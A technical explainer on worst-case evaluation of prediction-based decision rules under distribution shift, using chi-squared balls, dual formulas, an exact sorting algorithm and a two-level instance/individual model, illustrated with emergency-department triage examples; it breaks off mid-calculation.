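# Worst-case evaluation of a predictive decision rule under distribution shift, using chi-squared balls around the data

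## What the evaluation asks, and the terms it needs

Worst-case evaluation under distribution shift is a statistical method for estimating how much harm a prediction-based rule could do if applied to people unlike those in the data, given a limit on how much they may differ. For example, an emergency department might have two places a day for an intensive treatment. A predictive model scores arriving patients by how likely they are to need the treatment, and staff give the places to the two with the highest scores. The department can work out from its records how well this rule would have served past patients. But next winter's patients may be older or have more respiratory illness, or the hospital may install the model at another site.

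Such changes happen in hospitals. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* tested models for appendicitis in children at a second hospital. The models predicted less well there than on their original data, partly because the share of children with appendicitis differed. *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies* reports El Arab and Al Moosa's finding that most machine-learning studies of triage came from a single centre and lacked external validation.

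### The rule and its loss

The model takes a patient's features x (age, medical history, vital signs) and predicts the outcome y, here whether the patient needs the treatment. An optimisation step then turns the predictions into an action. In the emergency department, it picks the two patients with the highest scores; elsewhere, it might weigh different treatment costs against a budget. The model and the optimisation step together make up the decision rule. An instance is one occasion on which someone decides for a whole group, such as one day in the department, and an individual is one member of that group, with features x and outcome y.

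To say how badly a day went, one needs a loss. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, use the regret of the chosen action. Write f(Z, Y) for the value of action Z when the true outcomes are Y, Z\*(Y) for the best action given those outcomes, and Z\*(Ŷ) for the action that looks best given the predictions Ŷ. The decision loss is then

$$DL(Y,\hat Y) = f\big(Z^*(Y),\,Y\big) - f\big(Z^*(\hat Y),\,Y\big).$$

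Ren and colleagues also allow a ratio in place of the difference. Suppose five patients arrive on one day, and the value of an action is the number of treated patients who needed treatment:

| Patient | Predicted need | Needed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | no |
| C | 0.6 | yes |
| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.1 | no |

The staff treat A and B, but only A needed treatment. With hindsight, they could have treated two patients who needed it, so the decision loss for the day is 1.

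The error rate can change while the decision loss stays the same, and the reverse can also happen. If a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of need, the model is wrong about B and D, so its error rate is two in five. If D's score rises to 0.55, the error rate falls to one in five, but the staff still treat A and B and the decision loss stays at 1. If B's score falls to 0.55 instead, the error rate stays at two in five, but C takes second place and the decision loss drops to zero. The error rate is a separable loss, meaning an average of one term per individual, but the decision loss isn't separable because the effect of a wrong score depends on who else came in that day.

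This matters when searching for a bad population. In an example from Ren and colleagues, an emergency department sees two types of patient. Patients of the first type have very noisy outcomes but almost never need intensive treatment. Those of the second type are easier to predict, but their needs vary a lot. A search for the population with the worst predictive accuracy would select patients of the first type, for whom nearly any allocation is fine because hardly anyone needs the treatment. Deciding whom to treat is hard when the department is full of patients of the second type.

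### How far a population has moved

Suppose the records hold n cases. For the decision loss, a case is a whole day, because the loss is defined for the day as a whole. For a separable loss, a case can be a single patient. The empirical distribution gives every case probability 1/n. Distribution shift means that the distribution in use differs from the one behind the records. The simplest way to imitate it is to replace the weight 1/n on each case i with a non-negative weight q_i, where the weights sum to 1. For example, putting more weight on the January days imitates a more wintry year.

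The chi-squared divergence measures how far the weights have moved:

$$\chi^2(q) = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2 - 1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(n q_i - 1)^2 .$$

The second form is easier to read. The ratio of a case's new weight to its old one is n·q_i, and the divergence is the average squared distance of these ratios from 1. Take four cases:

| Weights | Sum of squares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0 |
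| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 3 |

Equal weights give a value of 0. In the second row, one case has 1.6 times its old weight and each of the others has 0.8 times its old weight, which gives 0.12. Dropping half of the cases and sharing their weight equally among the rest gives 1, regardless of the number of cases. The largest possible value is n − 1, which occurs when a single case has all the weight.

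The ambiguity set is the set of distributions over which the worst case is taken. Here it contains every reweighting of the recorded cases whose divergence from the empirical distribution is at most a radius ρ, and it is usually called a ball around the data. A kind of patient who never appears in the records therefore has weight zero in every distribution in the ball.

### The evaluation problem

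Fix the decision rule and let ℓ_i be its loss on case i. The worst-case loss at radius ρ is

$$L(\rho) = \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad n\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2 - 1 \le \rho,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1,\quad q_i \ge 0 .$$

Only the weights q vary. The model and the optimisation step stay as they are, and so do the recorded features and outcomes.

Suppose the four cases are four days, and the department's decision losses on them were 2, 0, 0 and 0. At ρ = 0, only equal weights are permitted, and the expected loss is the ordinary average, 0.5. At ρ = 0.12, the ball also includes the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which raise the expected loss to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. No other weights in the ball give a higher expected loss, because putting more than 0.4 on the first day would push the divergence above 0.12 even if the other three days shared the remainder equally. At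 ρ = 3, all the weight can go to the first day, and the worst-case loss is 2, the largest observed loss. One can find the worst-case loss by hand for four days, and with a short formula or a one-dimensional search for thousands of cases with unequal losses.

The calculation gives the weights as well as the number, and the weights are often more useful. They identify the days on which the rule does badly, and a clinician can check whether those days share anything, such as an influenza peak or an unusual mix of ages. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, propose using a subpopulation that the model serves badly to guide further development, or as part of a warning label for users.

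A single ball over days allows the days to be reweighted but leaves the patients within each day unchanged. Ren and colleagues therefore set two radii, ρ_ξ for reweighting instances (here, days) and ρ_ind for reweighting individuals (patients) within each instance.

### Held-out averages, new hospitals and robust training

The most common check on a model is its average loss on held-out data, which are cases the developers kept out of training. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard tools for this check, assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution. The held-out average is the worst-case loss at radius zero. A worst-case calculation should also use held-out cases, because a model's losses on its training cases tend to be too small, and reweighting those cases does not correct this.

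A stricter check is to test the model on one known new population. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* did this with a model that reads emergency triage notes. At a second hospital, from 2012 to 2021, the model caught 73% of self-harm presentations, and 71% of the presentations it flagged were self-harm. These figures also varied from quarter to quarter, and the share of flagged presentations that were self-harm fell from early 2017 until early 2019 before recovering. When the researchers retrained the model on the second hospital's notes alone, they needed all six years of notes from 2012 to 2017 to match its performance at the original site. They estimated the work of gathering that data at 6,320 person-hours.

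For that hospital, a test of this kind is better evidence than any reweighting of old records, because it picks up changes that the old records don't contain. But Subbaswamy and colleagues note that a user can conclude little about a third site if nobody can fully describe how the tested datasets differ, or if the datasets are too alike. Some tests would also be unethical. For example, a lender can't ethically force its customers to change their spending to see how a credit model performs. Worst-case evaluation needs no new data and covers every population in the ball at once, but it doesn't indicate how likely any of those populations is.

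The procedure that readers most easily confuse with worst-case evaluation is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which uses the same ball to choose a model. DRO solves

$$\min_{m}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(m),$$

with the same limits on q, where m ranges over the models that the developer could train. *3D-Learning* (2026) is a recent instance that trains a predictor against the worst-case decision objective itself. In a single-ball evaluation the losses ℓ_i are a list of numbers, and someone computes them once. In DRO training every adjustment to the model changes the whole list, and with it the weights that do the most damage, so the two optimisations have to proceed together.

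DRO also differs in purpose: it produces a new model, while evaluation judges an existing one, as a regulator or a hospital that has bought its model from a vendor needs to do. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes its aim as "proactive worst-case evaluation of a fixed model, not optimization". Much of the DRO literature is of limited help here, because an upper bound on worst-case risk can be good enough for training but a poor estimate to report. Subbaswamy and colleagues observed that earlier work had trained models to minimise worst-case risk, or upper bounds on it, and had paid little attention to estimating that risk accurately.

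### Where the method comes from

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the idea of guarding against the worst distribution in a set to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early work mostly used sets defined by means, variances and other moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Kuhn and colleagues use the term "nature's subproblem" for the inner maximisation, which finds the worst distribution in the set for a given decision. Worst-case evaluation solves only this subproblem.

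Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013) introduced balls around the observed frequencies in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*. They studied a family of divergences that includes chi-squared, and showed that the balls serve as approximate confidence sets for unknown probabilities and that the robust problem usually stays tractable. Namkoong and Duchi (2016) brought the problem into machine learning in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, with algorithms that train a model under such a ball using little more computation than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

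These papers define the divergence differently, so a radius taken from one has to be converted for use in another. In the 2011 discussion version of their paper, Ben-Tal and colleagues call the divergence defined above the "modified χ²-distance" and use "χ²-distance" for a version that divides by the new weights instead of the old. Namkoong and Duchi multiply the divergence by one half and limit it to ρ/n, so their ρ corresponds to a radius of 2ρ/n here. With n = 100 cases, for example, ρ = 3 corresponds to a radius of 0.06.

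The balls differ in meaning as well as scale. In both of these papers, the ball represents uncertainty about a fixed population given a finite sample, so it can shrink as data accumulate. In an evaluation of distribution shift, the ball represents populations that actually differ from the one sampled, so even a million more records from the same hospital would be no reason to make it smaller.

Work on evaluating fixed models adopted this second meaning. Subbaswamy and colleagues let the user hold some variables fixed and shift others, for instance changing how clinicians order tests while keeping the patient population the same. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's performance on the worst subpopulation of a given size. According to Ren and colleagues, previous work in this line used separable losses, and theirs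 was the first to account for the downstream optimisation when assessing worst-case shift. They added the two-level set because patients who arrive on the same day are not independent draws, since one patient with a respiratory illness makes others more likely.

### The order of work

An evaluation goes through six steps.

1. Choose the loss. If the predictions feed a decision about a group, this is the decision loss. A separable loss such as the error rate is right only when each prediction matters by itself.
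2. Choose the set, which means settling whether instances, individuals within instances, or both may change weight.
3. Set the radii, preferably before seeing any results, since a large enough radius can make almost any rule look bad.
4. Compute the worst-case loss and the weights that produce it.
5. Check the precision. Another sample of days would have given another estimate, and where the loss depends on the whole group the algorithm may also stop short of the true maximum.
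6. Interpret the result by looking at the cases that gained weight and judging whether a population like that could turn up.

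## Computing the worst case over one chi-squared ball

The worst-case loss over a single ball depends only on the radius ρ and the list of losses ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n. This section uses a separable loss, so each case is one patient, but the formulas work for any list with one number per case, including daily decision losses.

The example throughout has five patients. A model has predicted each patient's chance of needing treatment, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the patient needed treatment, 0 if not). The losses are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.3 and their variance is 0.112, dividing by n rather than by n − 1 as statistical software often does.

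### Small radii, where every weight stays positive

Write each new weight as q_i = (1 + d_i)/n, so that d_i is the proportional change in the weight of case i. A case with d_i = 0.5 counts one and a half times as much as before. The weights sum to 1 if the d_i average zero, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of the d_i². Writing ℓ̄ for the mean loss, the expected loss under the new weights is

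$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i = \bar\ell + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d_i\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

To find the worst case, one has to make the last term as large as possible while keeping the average of the d_i² at or below ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the term can't exceed √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. It reaches that limit when each d_i is proportional to ℓ_i − ℓ̄. With V for the variance, this gives

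$$L(\rho)=\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho V},\qquad q_i=\frac{1}{n}\left[1+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{V}}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\right].$$

The weights increase linearly with the loss, and a case with the average loss keeps its original weight. At ρ = 0.1, the worst-case loss for the five patients is 0.3 + √0.0112 = 0.406. The weight on the patient with a loss of 0.9 rises from 0.2 to 0.31, and the weight on each patient with a loss of 0 falls to 0.14. At ρ = 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.537.

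The added loss is proportional to the square root of the radius, so it increases fastest when the radius is small, and doubling it requires quadrupling the radius. A radius of 0.1 adds 0.106 to the mean loss, while a radius of 0.5 adds only 0.237.

Reweighting can raise the average loss only if the losses differ, which is why the worst case depends on the variance. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.35 on every patient. Its average is worse than the first model's 0.3, but its worst-case loss is also 0.35 at any radius, which is lower than the first model's once ρ passes about 0.022. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for small balls the same pattern holds for every smooth divergence of this family. The worst case is roughly the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation times the square root of the radius, and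 only the constant depends on the divergence. The pattern doesn't hold for total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in the weights. In a small total-variation ball, the worst case moves weight from the case with the lowest loss to the case with the highest, so for a given radius the added loss depends only on the range of the losses.

### Larger radii, where some weights reach zero

The straight line can't continue forever, because the weights on the least harmful cases would become negative. The case with the smallest loss reaches zero first, when

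$$\rho = \frac{V}{(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})^2}.$$

For the five patients this is 0.112/0.09 = 1.244. Up to that radius the square-root formula is exact.

To go further, one needs the condition that the weights can't be negative. Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the limit on the divergence and another, η, to the requirement that the weights sum to 1. For a case whose weight is above zero, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ℓ_i − η = 2λn·q_i. A case with a loss below η would need a negative weight to satisfy this, so it gets zero instead. Dividing by the total removes λ:

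$$q_i=\frac{(\ell_i-\eta)_+}{\sum_{j=1}^n(\ell_j-\eta)_+},$$

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each weight is proportional to the part of the loss above the threshold η. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the same expression for distributions in general.

This formula also covers the small radii, where the threshold η lies below every loss. At ρ = 0.5, for example, η is −0.173. The threshold reaches 0 at ρ = 1.244 and keeps rising. At ρ = 2 it is 0.171, and the last three patients' losses exceed it by 0.029, 0.229 and 0.729. Dividing each excess by their sum gives weights of about 0.03, 0.23 and 0.74, and an expected loss of 0.763.

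| Radius ρ | Weight on each loss of 0 | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.4 | Weight on 0.9 | Worst-case loss | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| 1.244 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
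| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.969 |

The weight on the patient with a loss of 0.2 reaches zero at ρ = 2.27. At ρ = 4 all the weight is on the patient with the highest loss, so a larger radius doesn't change the worst case. The square-root formula gives 0.969 at ρ = 4, which is higher than any loss in the data.

A theorem of Namkoong and Duchi, as adapted by Staib, Wilder and Jegelka (2018) in *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization*, implies that the square-root formula is never too low and that, for losses between 0 and B, it is too high by at most Bρ. For losses between 0 and 0.9, the error is therefore below 0.01 at ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 2 the bound is useless because it allows an error of 1.8, although the actual error in the example is only 0.01. The radius at which weights reach zero is worth checking before using the formula, because a single case with a loss far below the rest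 can make that radius small. The check takes one line of arithmetic.

### The dual formula

The worst-case loss can also be written as a minimum over the threshold alone:

$$L(\rho)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}\right\}.$$

This is the dual of the original problem. It replaces a search over n weights with a search over one number. To see why no reweighting in the ball can do worse, take any weights q in the ball and any number η. Then

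$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i \;\le\; \eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+ \;\le\; \eta+\sqrt{n\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}.$$

The first step drops negative terms, and the second applies Cauchy–Schwarz again. Since n times the sum of the squared weights is at most 1 + ρ in the ball, the right-hand side is at most the expression in the dual. These bounds hold with equality when the weights are proportional to (ℓ_i − η)₊ and lie on the boundary of the ball.

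Every choice of the threshold η gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For the five patients at ρ = 2, thresholds of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give bounds of 0.778, 0.766, 0.764 and 0.771, and the minimum is 0.763, at η = 0.171. The expected loss under any set of weights inside the ball is a lower bound. An answer from someone else's code is therefore correct if the reported weights are in the ball and their expected loss equals the dual expression at the reported threshold.

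*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) uses the dual to show that guarding against the worst distribution in such a ball is equivalent to controlling the tail of the losses, because only losses above the best threshold count. At ρ = 2, the two patients with zero loss do not affect the worst-case loss. If their losses were 0.1 instead of 0, the ordinary average would rise to 0.34, but the worst-case loss would still be 0.763.

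One can find the threshold by bisection. For a given η, form the weights and compute their divergence, which equals

$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\right)^2}-1.$$

Bisection raises the threshold η when the divergence is below ρ and lowers it when the divergence is above ρ. In the example, the search starts with η between 0 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 gives a divergence of 1.57, 0.15 gives 1.85, and 0.175 gives 2.03, so the answer lies just under 0.175. Levy and colleagues give the computation time as roughly n times the logarithm of B/ε for an accuracy of ε, where B is the largest possible loss. They use bisection in their code because it is simple and stable.

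Some papers subtract a penalty for divergence from the expected loss instead of limiting the divergence. In the scaling of Levy and colleagues, a penalty of λ times half the divergence gives the mean plus V/(2λ), as long as λ is large enough to keep every weight at or above zero. With λ = 0.3, that is 0.487 for the five patients. The weights are the same as those in the table at ρ = 1.244, where the expected loss is 0.673. The penalised value is lower because it includes the subtracted penalty, so it should not be reported as a worst-case loss.

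### The exact sorting algorithm

Bisection finds only an approximate threshold. Staib and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the exact solution in O(n log n) time, most of it spent sorting the losses. They needed an exact solution because two reweightings can give almost the same expected loss but put their weight on different cases, which would update the model in different directions during training. In an evaluation, such a difference in weights would mislead a clinician who uses them to see which patients the model predicts poorly for.

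The algorithm rests on a neat fact about the clipped solution. Suppose only the m largest losses keep any weight. Spreading the weight evenly over those m cases already costs a divergence of n/m − 1. What remains of the radius, measured as a divergence among the m cases alone, is

$$a_m=(1+\rho)\,\frac{m}{n}-1.$$

Once the radius is large enough that some weights reach zero, the problem has the same form as the small-radius problem, with m cases instead of n and a_m instead of ρ. Only m is unknown, and it has at most n possible values. Staib and colleagues write the algorithm for the smallest expected reward, so the version below reverses the signs and uses this report's scaling.

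1. Sort the losses from largest to smallest, ℓ_(1) ≥ … ≥ ℓ_(n).
2. Count the k cases that share the largest loss. If ρ ≥ n/k − 1, give each of them weight 1/k and stop, because the worst-case loss is the largest loss.
3. For every m with a_m > 0, compute the mean μ_m and the variance s_m² of the m largest losses. Running totals of the losses and their squares make this quick.
4. For each such m, compute the candidate value

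$$v_m=\mu_m+\min\left\{\sqrt{a_m s_m^2},\;\frac{s_m^2}{\mu_m-\ell_{(m)}}\right\}.$$

5. The largest v_m is the worst-case loss. If it comes from the first term in the braces, the threshold is η = μ_m − s_m/√a_m; if it comes from the second, η = ℓ_(m). The weights follow from the threshold.

The first term in the braces is the square-root formula for the m cases. The second is the point at which the smallest of the m losses would have zero weight, and the minimum stops the candidate there. Every candidate therefore comes from a legitimate reweighting, and none can exceed the true worst case. For the five patients at ρ = 2, the candidates are:

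| Cases kept, m | Mean of their losses | Variance | Radius left, a_m | Candidate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.112 | 2.0 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.112 | 1.4 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.087 | 0.8 | **0.763** |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.063 | 0.2 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 | below 0 | none |

Nearly equal values can come from different weights. The values for m = 3 and m = 2 differ by less than 0.002, but the row for m = 2 gives no weight to the patient with a loss of 0.2 and about 0.28 to the patient with a loss of 0.4.

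The displayed formula for the running means in the appendix of Staib and colleagues omits the division by the number of cases, which their pseudocode includes. When k ≥ 2 cases share the largest loss and the radius exceeds n/k − 1, the worst-case weights aren't unique, since any uneven split among those cases that stays in the ball gives the same loss. The equal split in step 2 is a sensible convention.

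The two-level method of Ren and colleagues solves the same problem with a subroutine called *gradmax*, which finds the allowed weights that maximise a weighted sum. The method runs *gradmax* many times for the individuals in each instance, using gradients in place of losses, and once at the end over the instances, using each instance's average loss.

### Losses that are either 0 or 1

For a classifier's error rate, every loss is 0 or 1, and the whole calculation reduces to one short formula. Let e be the error rate on the recorded cases. The mean loss is e and the variance is e(1 − e), so

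$$L(\rho)=\min\left\{1,\;e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}\right\}.$$

One can also get this directly. Let t be the total weight on the cases that the classifier gets wrong. The cheapest way to reach a given t is to share it equally among those cases and to share the remainder equally among the others. The divergence is then

$$\frac{t^2}{e}+\frac{(1-t)^2}{1-e}-1=\frac{(t-e)^2}{e(1-e)},$$

and setting this equal to ρ gives the formula. No clipped stage comes in between, because all the correctly classified cases have the same loss and lose their last weight together, at ρ = (1 − e)/e. At that radius the worst-case error rate reaches 1.

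With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.25, the worst-case error rate is 0.1 + √0.0225 = 0.25. It reaches 1 at ρ = 9. The increase is proportionally larger for better classifiers. At ρ = 0.25, an error rate of 1% becomes 6%, and one of 30% becomes 53%.

The formula depends only on e and ρ, so at a given radius it never reverses the ranking of two classifiers by ordinary error rate. When losses vary in size, the ranking can change, as with the model above whose loss was always 0.35. The formula also helps in choosing a radius, because t is the largest share that any group making up a fraction e of the records can reach inside the ball.

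### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance, is the mean of the worst share α of the losses. For the five patients and α = 0.4, it is the mean of 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.65. When αn isn't a whole number, the last case is weighted by the remaining fraction. With α = 1/3, the worst share is one and two-thirds patients, and the CVaR is (0.9 + ⅔ × 0.4)/1⅔ = 0.70. Gotoh and colleagues instead label CVaR by the share left out, so their 0.95 level corresponds to the worst 5%.

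CVaR is also a worst case over reweightings. The limit applies to each weight separately, and no case may have more than 1/α times its old weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_q\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i=1.$$

Levy and colleagues show how such a cap fits inside a chi-squared ball. If every q_i is at most 1/(αn), then n times the sum of the squared weights is at most 1/α times the sum of the weights, which is 1/α. The divergence is therefore at most 1/α − 1. Every reweighting that CVaR allows lies in the ball of that radius, so

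$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(1+\rho)}\le L(\rho).$$

At ρ = 2, the matching share is one third. CVaR at that share is 0.70, and the worst case over the ball is 0.763. The ball gives a higher value because it has no separate cap on the weight of a single patient. It puts a weight of 0.74 on the worst patient, whereas CVaR allows at most 0.6. At ρ = 4, both values equal the maximum, 0.9.

More strongly, the chi-squared worst case is itself a weighted average of CVaRs. Levy and colleagues use this fact in their proofs, and it can be checked by hand for a short list of losses. At ρ = 2, the worst-case loss of 0.763 equals 0.506 times the worst single loss (0.9), plus 0.405 times the mean of the worst two (0.65), plus 0.089 times the mean of the worst three (0.5). The three multipliers sum to 1. They depend on the losses as well as the radius, so no fixed mixture of CVaRs gives the worst case for every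 model.

CVaR is easier to explain to a hospital board than the chi-squared worst case, because "the average loss among the worst-served fifth of patients" doesn't mention a divergence. But CVaR weights everyone in that fifth equally. If the worst share consists of two losses, CVaR is the same whether they are 0.65 and 0.65 or 0.4 and 0.9, because both pairs have the same mean. The chi-squared worst case differs between the pairs because it puts more weight on the larger loss.

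### Converting a radius from another paper

The formulas above use this report's scaling for the radius. Staib and colleagues require the vector np − 1, where p is the vector of new weights, to have half its squared length at most ρ. The squared length is a sum over n cases, so their ρ corresponds to a radius of 2ρ/n here, the same conversion as for Namkoong and Duchi.

| Paper | What it limits to ρ | Radius in this reference | Value matching a radius of 2 when n = 5 |
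|---|---|---|---|
| Staib and colleagues | half the sum of (n·q_i − 1)² | 2ρ/n | 5 |
| Levy and colleagues | half the average of (n·q_i − 1)² | 2ρ | 1 |
| Gotoh and colleagues, chi-squared example | half the average of (n·q_i − 1)² | 2ρ | 1 |

The factor √(1 + ρ) in the dual accordingly appears as √(1 + 2ρ) in Levy and colleagues. Their paper defines the divergence with the factor of one half but computes it without that factor in the proof about capped weights. This inconsistency doesn't invalidate the proof, because a bound on the larger quantity also holds for the smaller one.

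A conversion error can be large. Staib and colleagues, for example, used a sample of 1,000 users and ρ = 10 to choose music bands that would appeal to a whole population of listeners. That ρ corresponds to a radius of 0.02 in the scaling used here. An analyst who entered 10 as the radius would get a ball wide enough to allow discarding all but the worst 91 users. When a paper or software package doesn't make its scaling clear, an analyst can check it by computing the divergence for the earlier example, in which half of the cases are dropped. The divergence is 1 in the scaling used here, one half in that of Levy and colleagues, and n/2 in that of Staib and colleagues.

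## Separating shifts between instances from shifts among individuals

A ball over individual patients limits how common each kind of patient can become, but it doesn't limit which patients arrive together, and the decision loss depends on that. Suppose an emergency department sees ten patients a day, has two places for an intensive treatment, and fills them using a score that is no better than chance. Over the year, half of all patients need the treatment. If exactly five of the ten need it every day, the staff treat one patient in need on average when they could have treated two, so the expected decision loss is 1. If instead everyone needs it on half of the days and nobody needs it on the other half, any choice of two patients is equally good, and the decision loss is always 0. The pooled patients are the same in both cases, so a ball over individuals is the same too.

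Real arrivals lie between these extremes. Suppose 40 patients come each day, and the share with a respiratory illness is 10% on half of the days and 30% on the other half. The average is eight respiratory patients a day. If each patient had a separate 20% chance of respiratory illness, the daily number would have a standard deviation of 2.5. With two kinds of day, it is 4.7, so days with many respiratory patients are much more common than you would expect from the pooled records.

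A ball over whole days keeps each day's patients together, but it includes no January day with a few more elderly patients than any January day observed so far. Ren and colleagues therefore use two radii.

### A hidden condition for each instance

Their model has two steps. It draws a condition ξ for the whole instance, then draws the individuals independently from a distribution that depends on ξ:

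$$\xi\sim P_\xi,\qquad (x_i,y_i)\mid\xi\ \overset{\text{iid}}{\sim}\ P_{\text{ind}}(\cdot\mid\xi),\quad i=1,\dots,n_j .$$

Here n_j is the number of individuals in instance j, and "iid" means independent draws from the same distribution. In the emergency department, ξ could represent the amount of illness in the community. Once ξ is fixed, one patient's illness carries no further information about the next patient's.

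Ren and colleagues justify the model with de Finetti's theorem, which they say guarantees a suitable ξ as long as the individuals are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The theorem in fact requires an infinite sequence of individuals in which the first n are exchangeable for every n. (It also requires the data to take values in a reasonably well-behaved space, and finite lists of numbers qualify.) There is then a random distribution, which serves as ξ, such that the individuals are independent draws from it given that distribution. The theorem doesn't identify ξ with the weather, the season or anything else a hospital could measure.

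For a finite group, exchangeability doesn't guarantee that outcomes are independent given a hidden condition. Suppose exactly one of two patients always has a respiratory illness, and each is equally likely to be the one. The patients are exchangeable, but if a hidden condition gave each an independent chance p of illness, the probability that both are ill would be the average of p². Since they are never both ill, p would always have to be 0, yet the first patient is ill half of the time. The model therefore can't represent cases in which one arrival makes a similar arrival less likely, as could happen if ambulances go elsewhere once a department has taken its first trauma patient.

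The two-step model is nearly right if the day's patients are a small part of a much longer exchangeable sequence. Given the values of the N people in the sequence, but not their order, the first n are random draws without replacement. Draws with replacement differ from these only if they pick someone twice, which has probability at most n(n − 1)/(2N). For 40 patients out of 100,000 people, this bound is about 0.008, so using the two-step model instead of the true distribution changes the probability of any event by less than one percentage point.

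### The feasible set

The hospital never observes ξ, and the method doesn't need it. Each recorded day j has some value ξ_j, and the patients recorded on that day are a sample from the distribution that belongs to it. Suppose there are k recorded instances. Let q_j be the new weight on instance j and r_ji the new weight on individual i within it. The feasible set, which is the ambiguity set for this problem, contains every combination of weights that satisfies

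$$k\sum_{j=1}^{k}q_j^2-1\le\rho_\xi,\qquad n_j\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}r_{ji}^2-1\le\rho_{\text{ind}}\ \text{ for every } j,$$

where all weights are non-negative, the q_j sum to 1, and the r_ji sum to 1 within each instance. Ren and colleagues allow other divergences in the definition and name chi-squared as an example.

One generates a day from such a distribution by picking a recorded day j with probability q_j, then drawing n_j patients with replacement from that day's records, using the weights r_ji. The new day can contain a combination of patients that was never recorded, but all of them come from day j. It has as many patients as day j had, so a distribution in the set can represent a shift toward busier days only by putting more weight on recorded days that were already busy.

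Because the two-level method draws individuals with replacement, it doesn't return the average decision loss on the recorded days even when both radii are zero. On the earlier day with patients A to E, for example, the decision loss was 1, but the expected loss is 0.56 when five patients are drawn from these five with replacement and equal weights. The loss falls partly because patient A, who has the highest score, appears at least twice on about 26% of the resampled days, so both places go to someone who needed treatment. An analyst should therefore compare the worst case with the resampled value at zero radii, as well as with the recorded average. For a separable loss, these two values are equal, because the expected loss depends only on the weight of each individual. Ren and colleagues note that a decision maker could add records believed to come from the same population, which would make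 repeated patients less common.

### One inner problem per instance, then one reweighting

Let F_j(r_j) be the expected decision loss on a day generated from instance j with weights r_j. The worst case is

$$\max_{q,\,r_1,\dots,r_k}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}q_j\,F_j(r_j).$$

The limit on r_j doesn't depend on q or on the weights within any other instance. No q_j is negative, so increasing any F_j never reduces the sum. One can therefore maximise each F_j separately, call the result v_j, and then choose the q_j to maximise the sum of q_j·v_j. The k inner problems can be solved in any order or in parallel.

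This works because each instance has its own radius. If the set instead limited the average divergence within instances, a large shift in one instance would leave less room for shifts in the others. The worst-case split would depend on the weights q, so one would have to solve for the weights and the shifts within instances together.

The outer problem is a worst case over one chi-squared ball with losses v_j, so the square-root formula or the sorting algorithm solves it exactly. The inner problems need an approximate algorithm because F_j multiplies the weights of all the patients drawn together and is generally not concave.

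Suppose the inner problems for three days have given worst cases of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and ρ_ξ is 0.25. The mean of the three is 0.4 and their variance is 0.0467, so the overall worst case is

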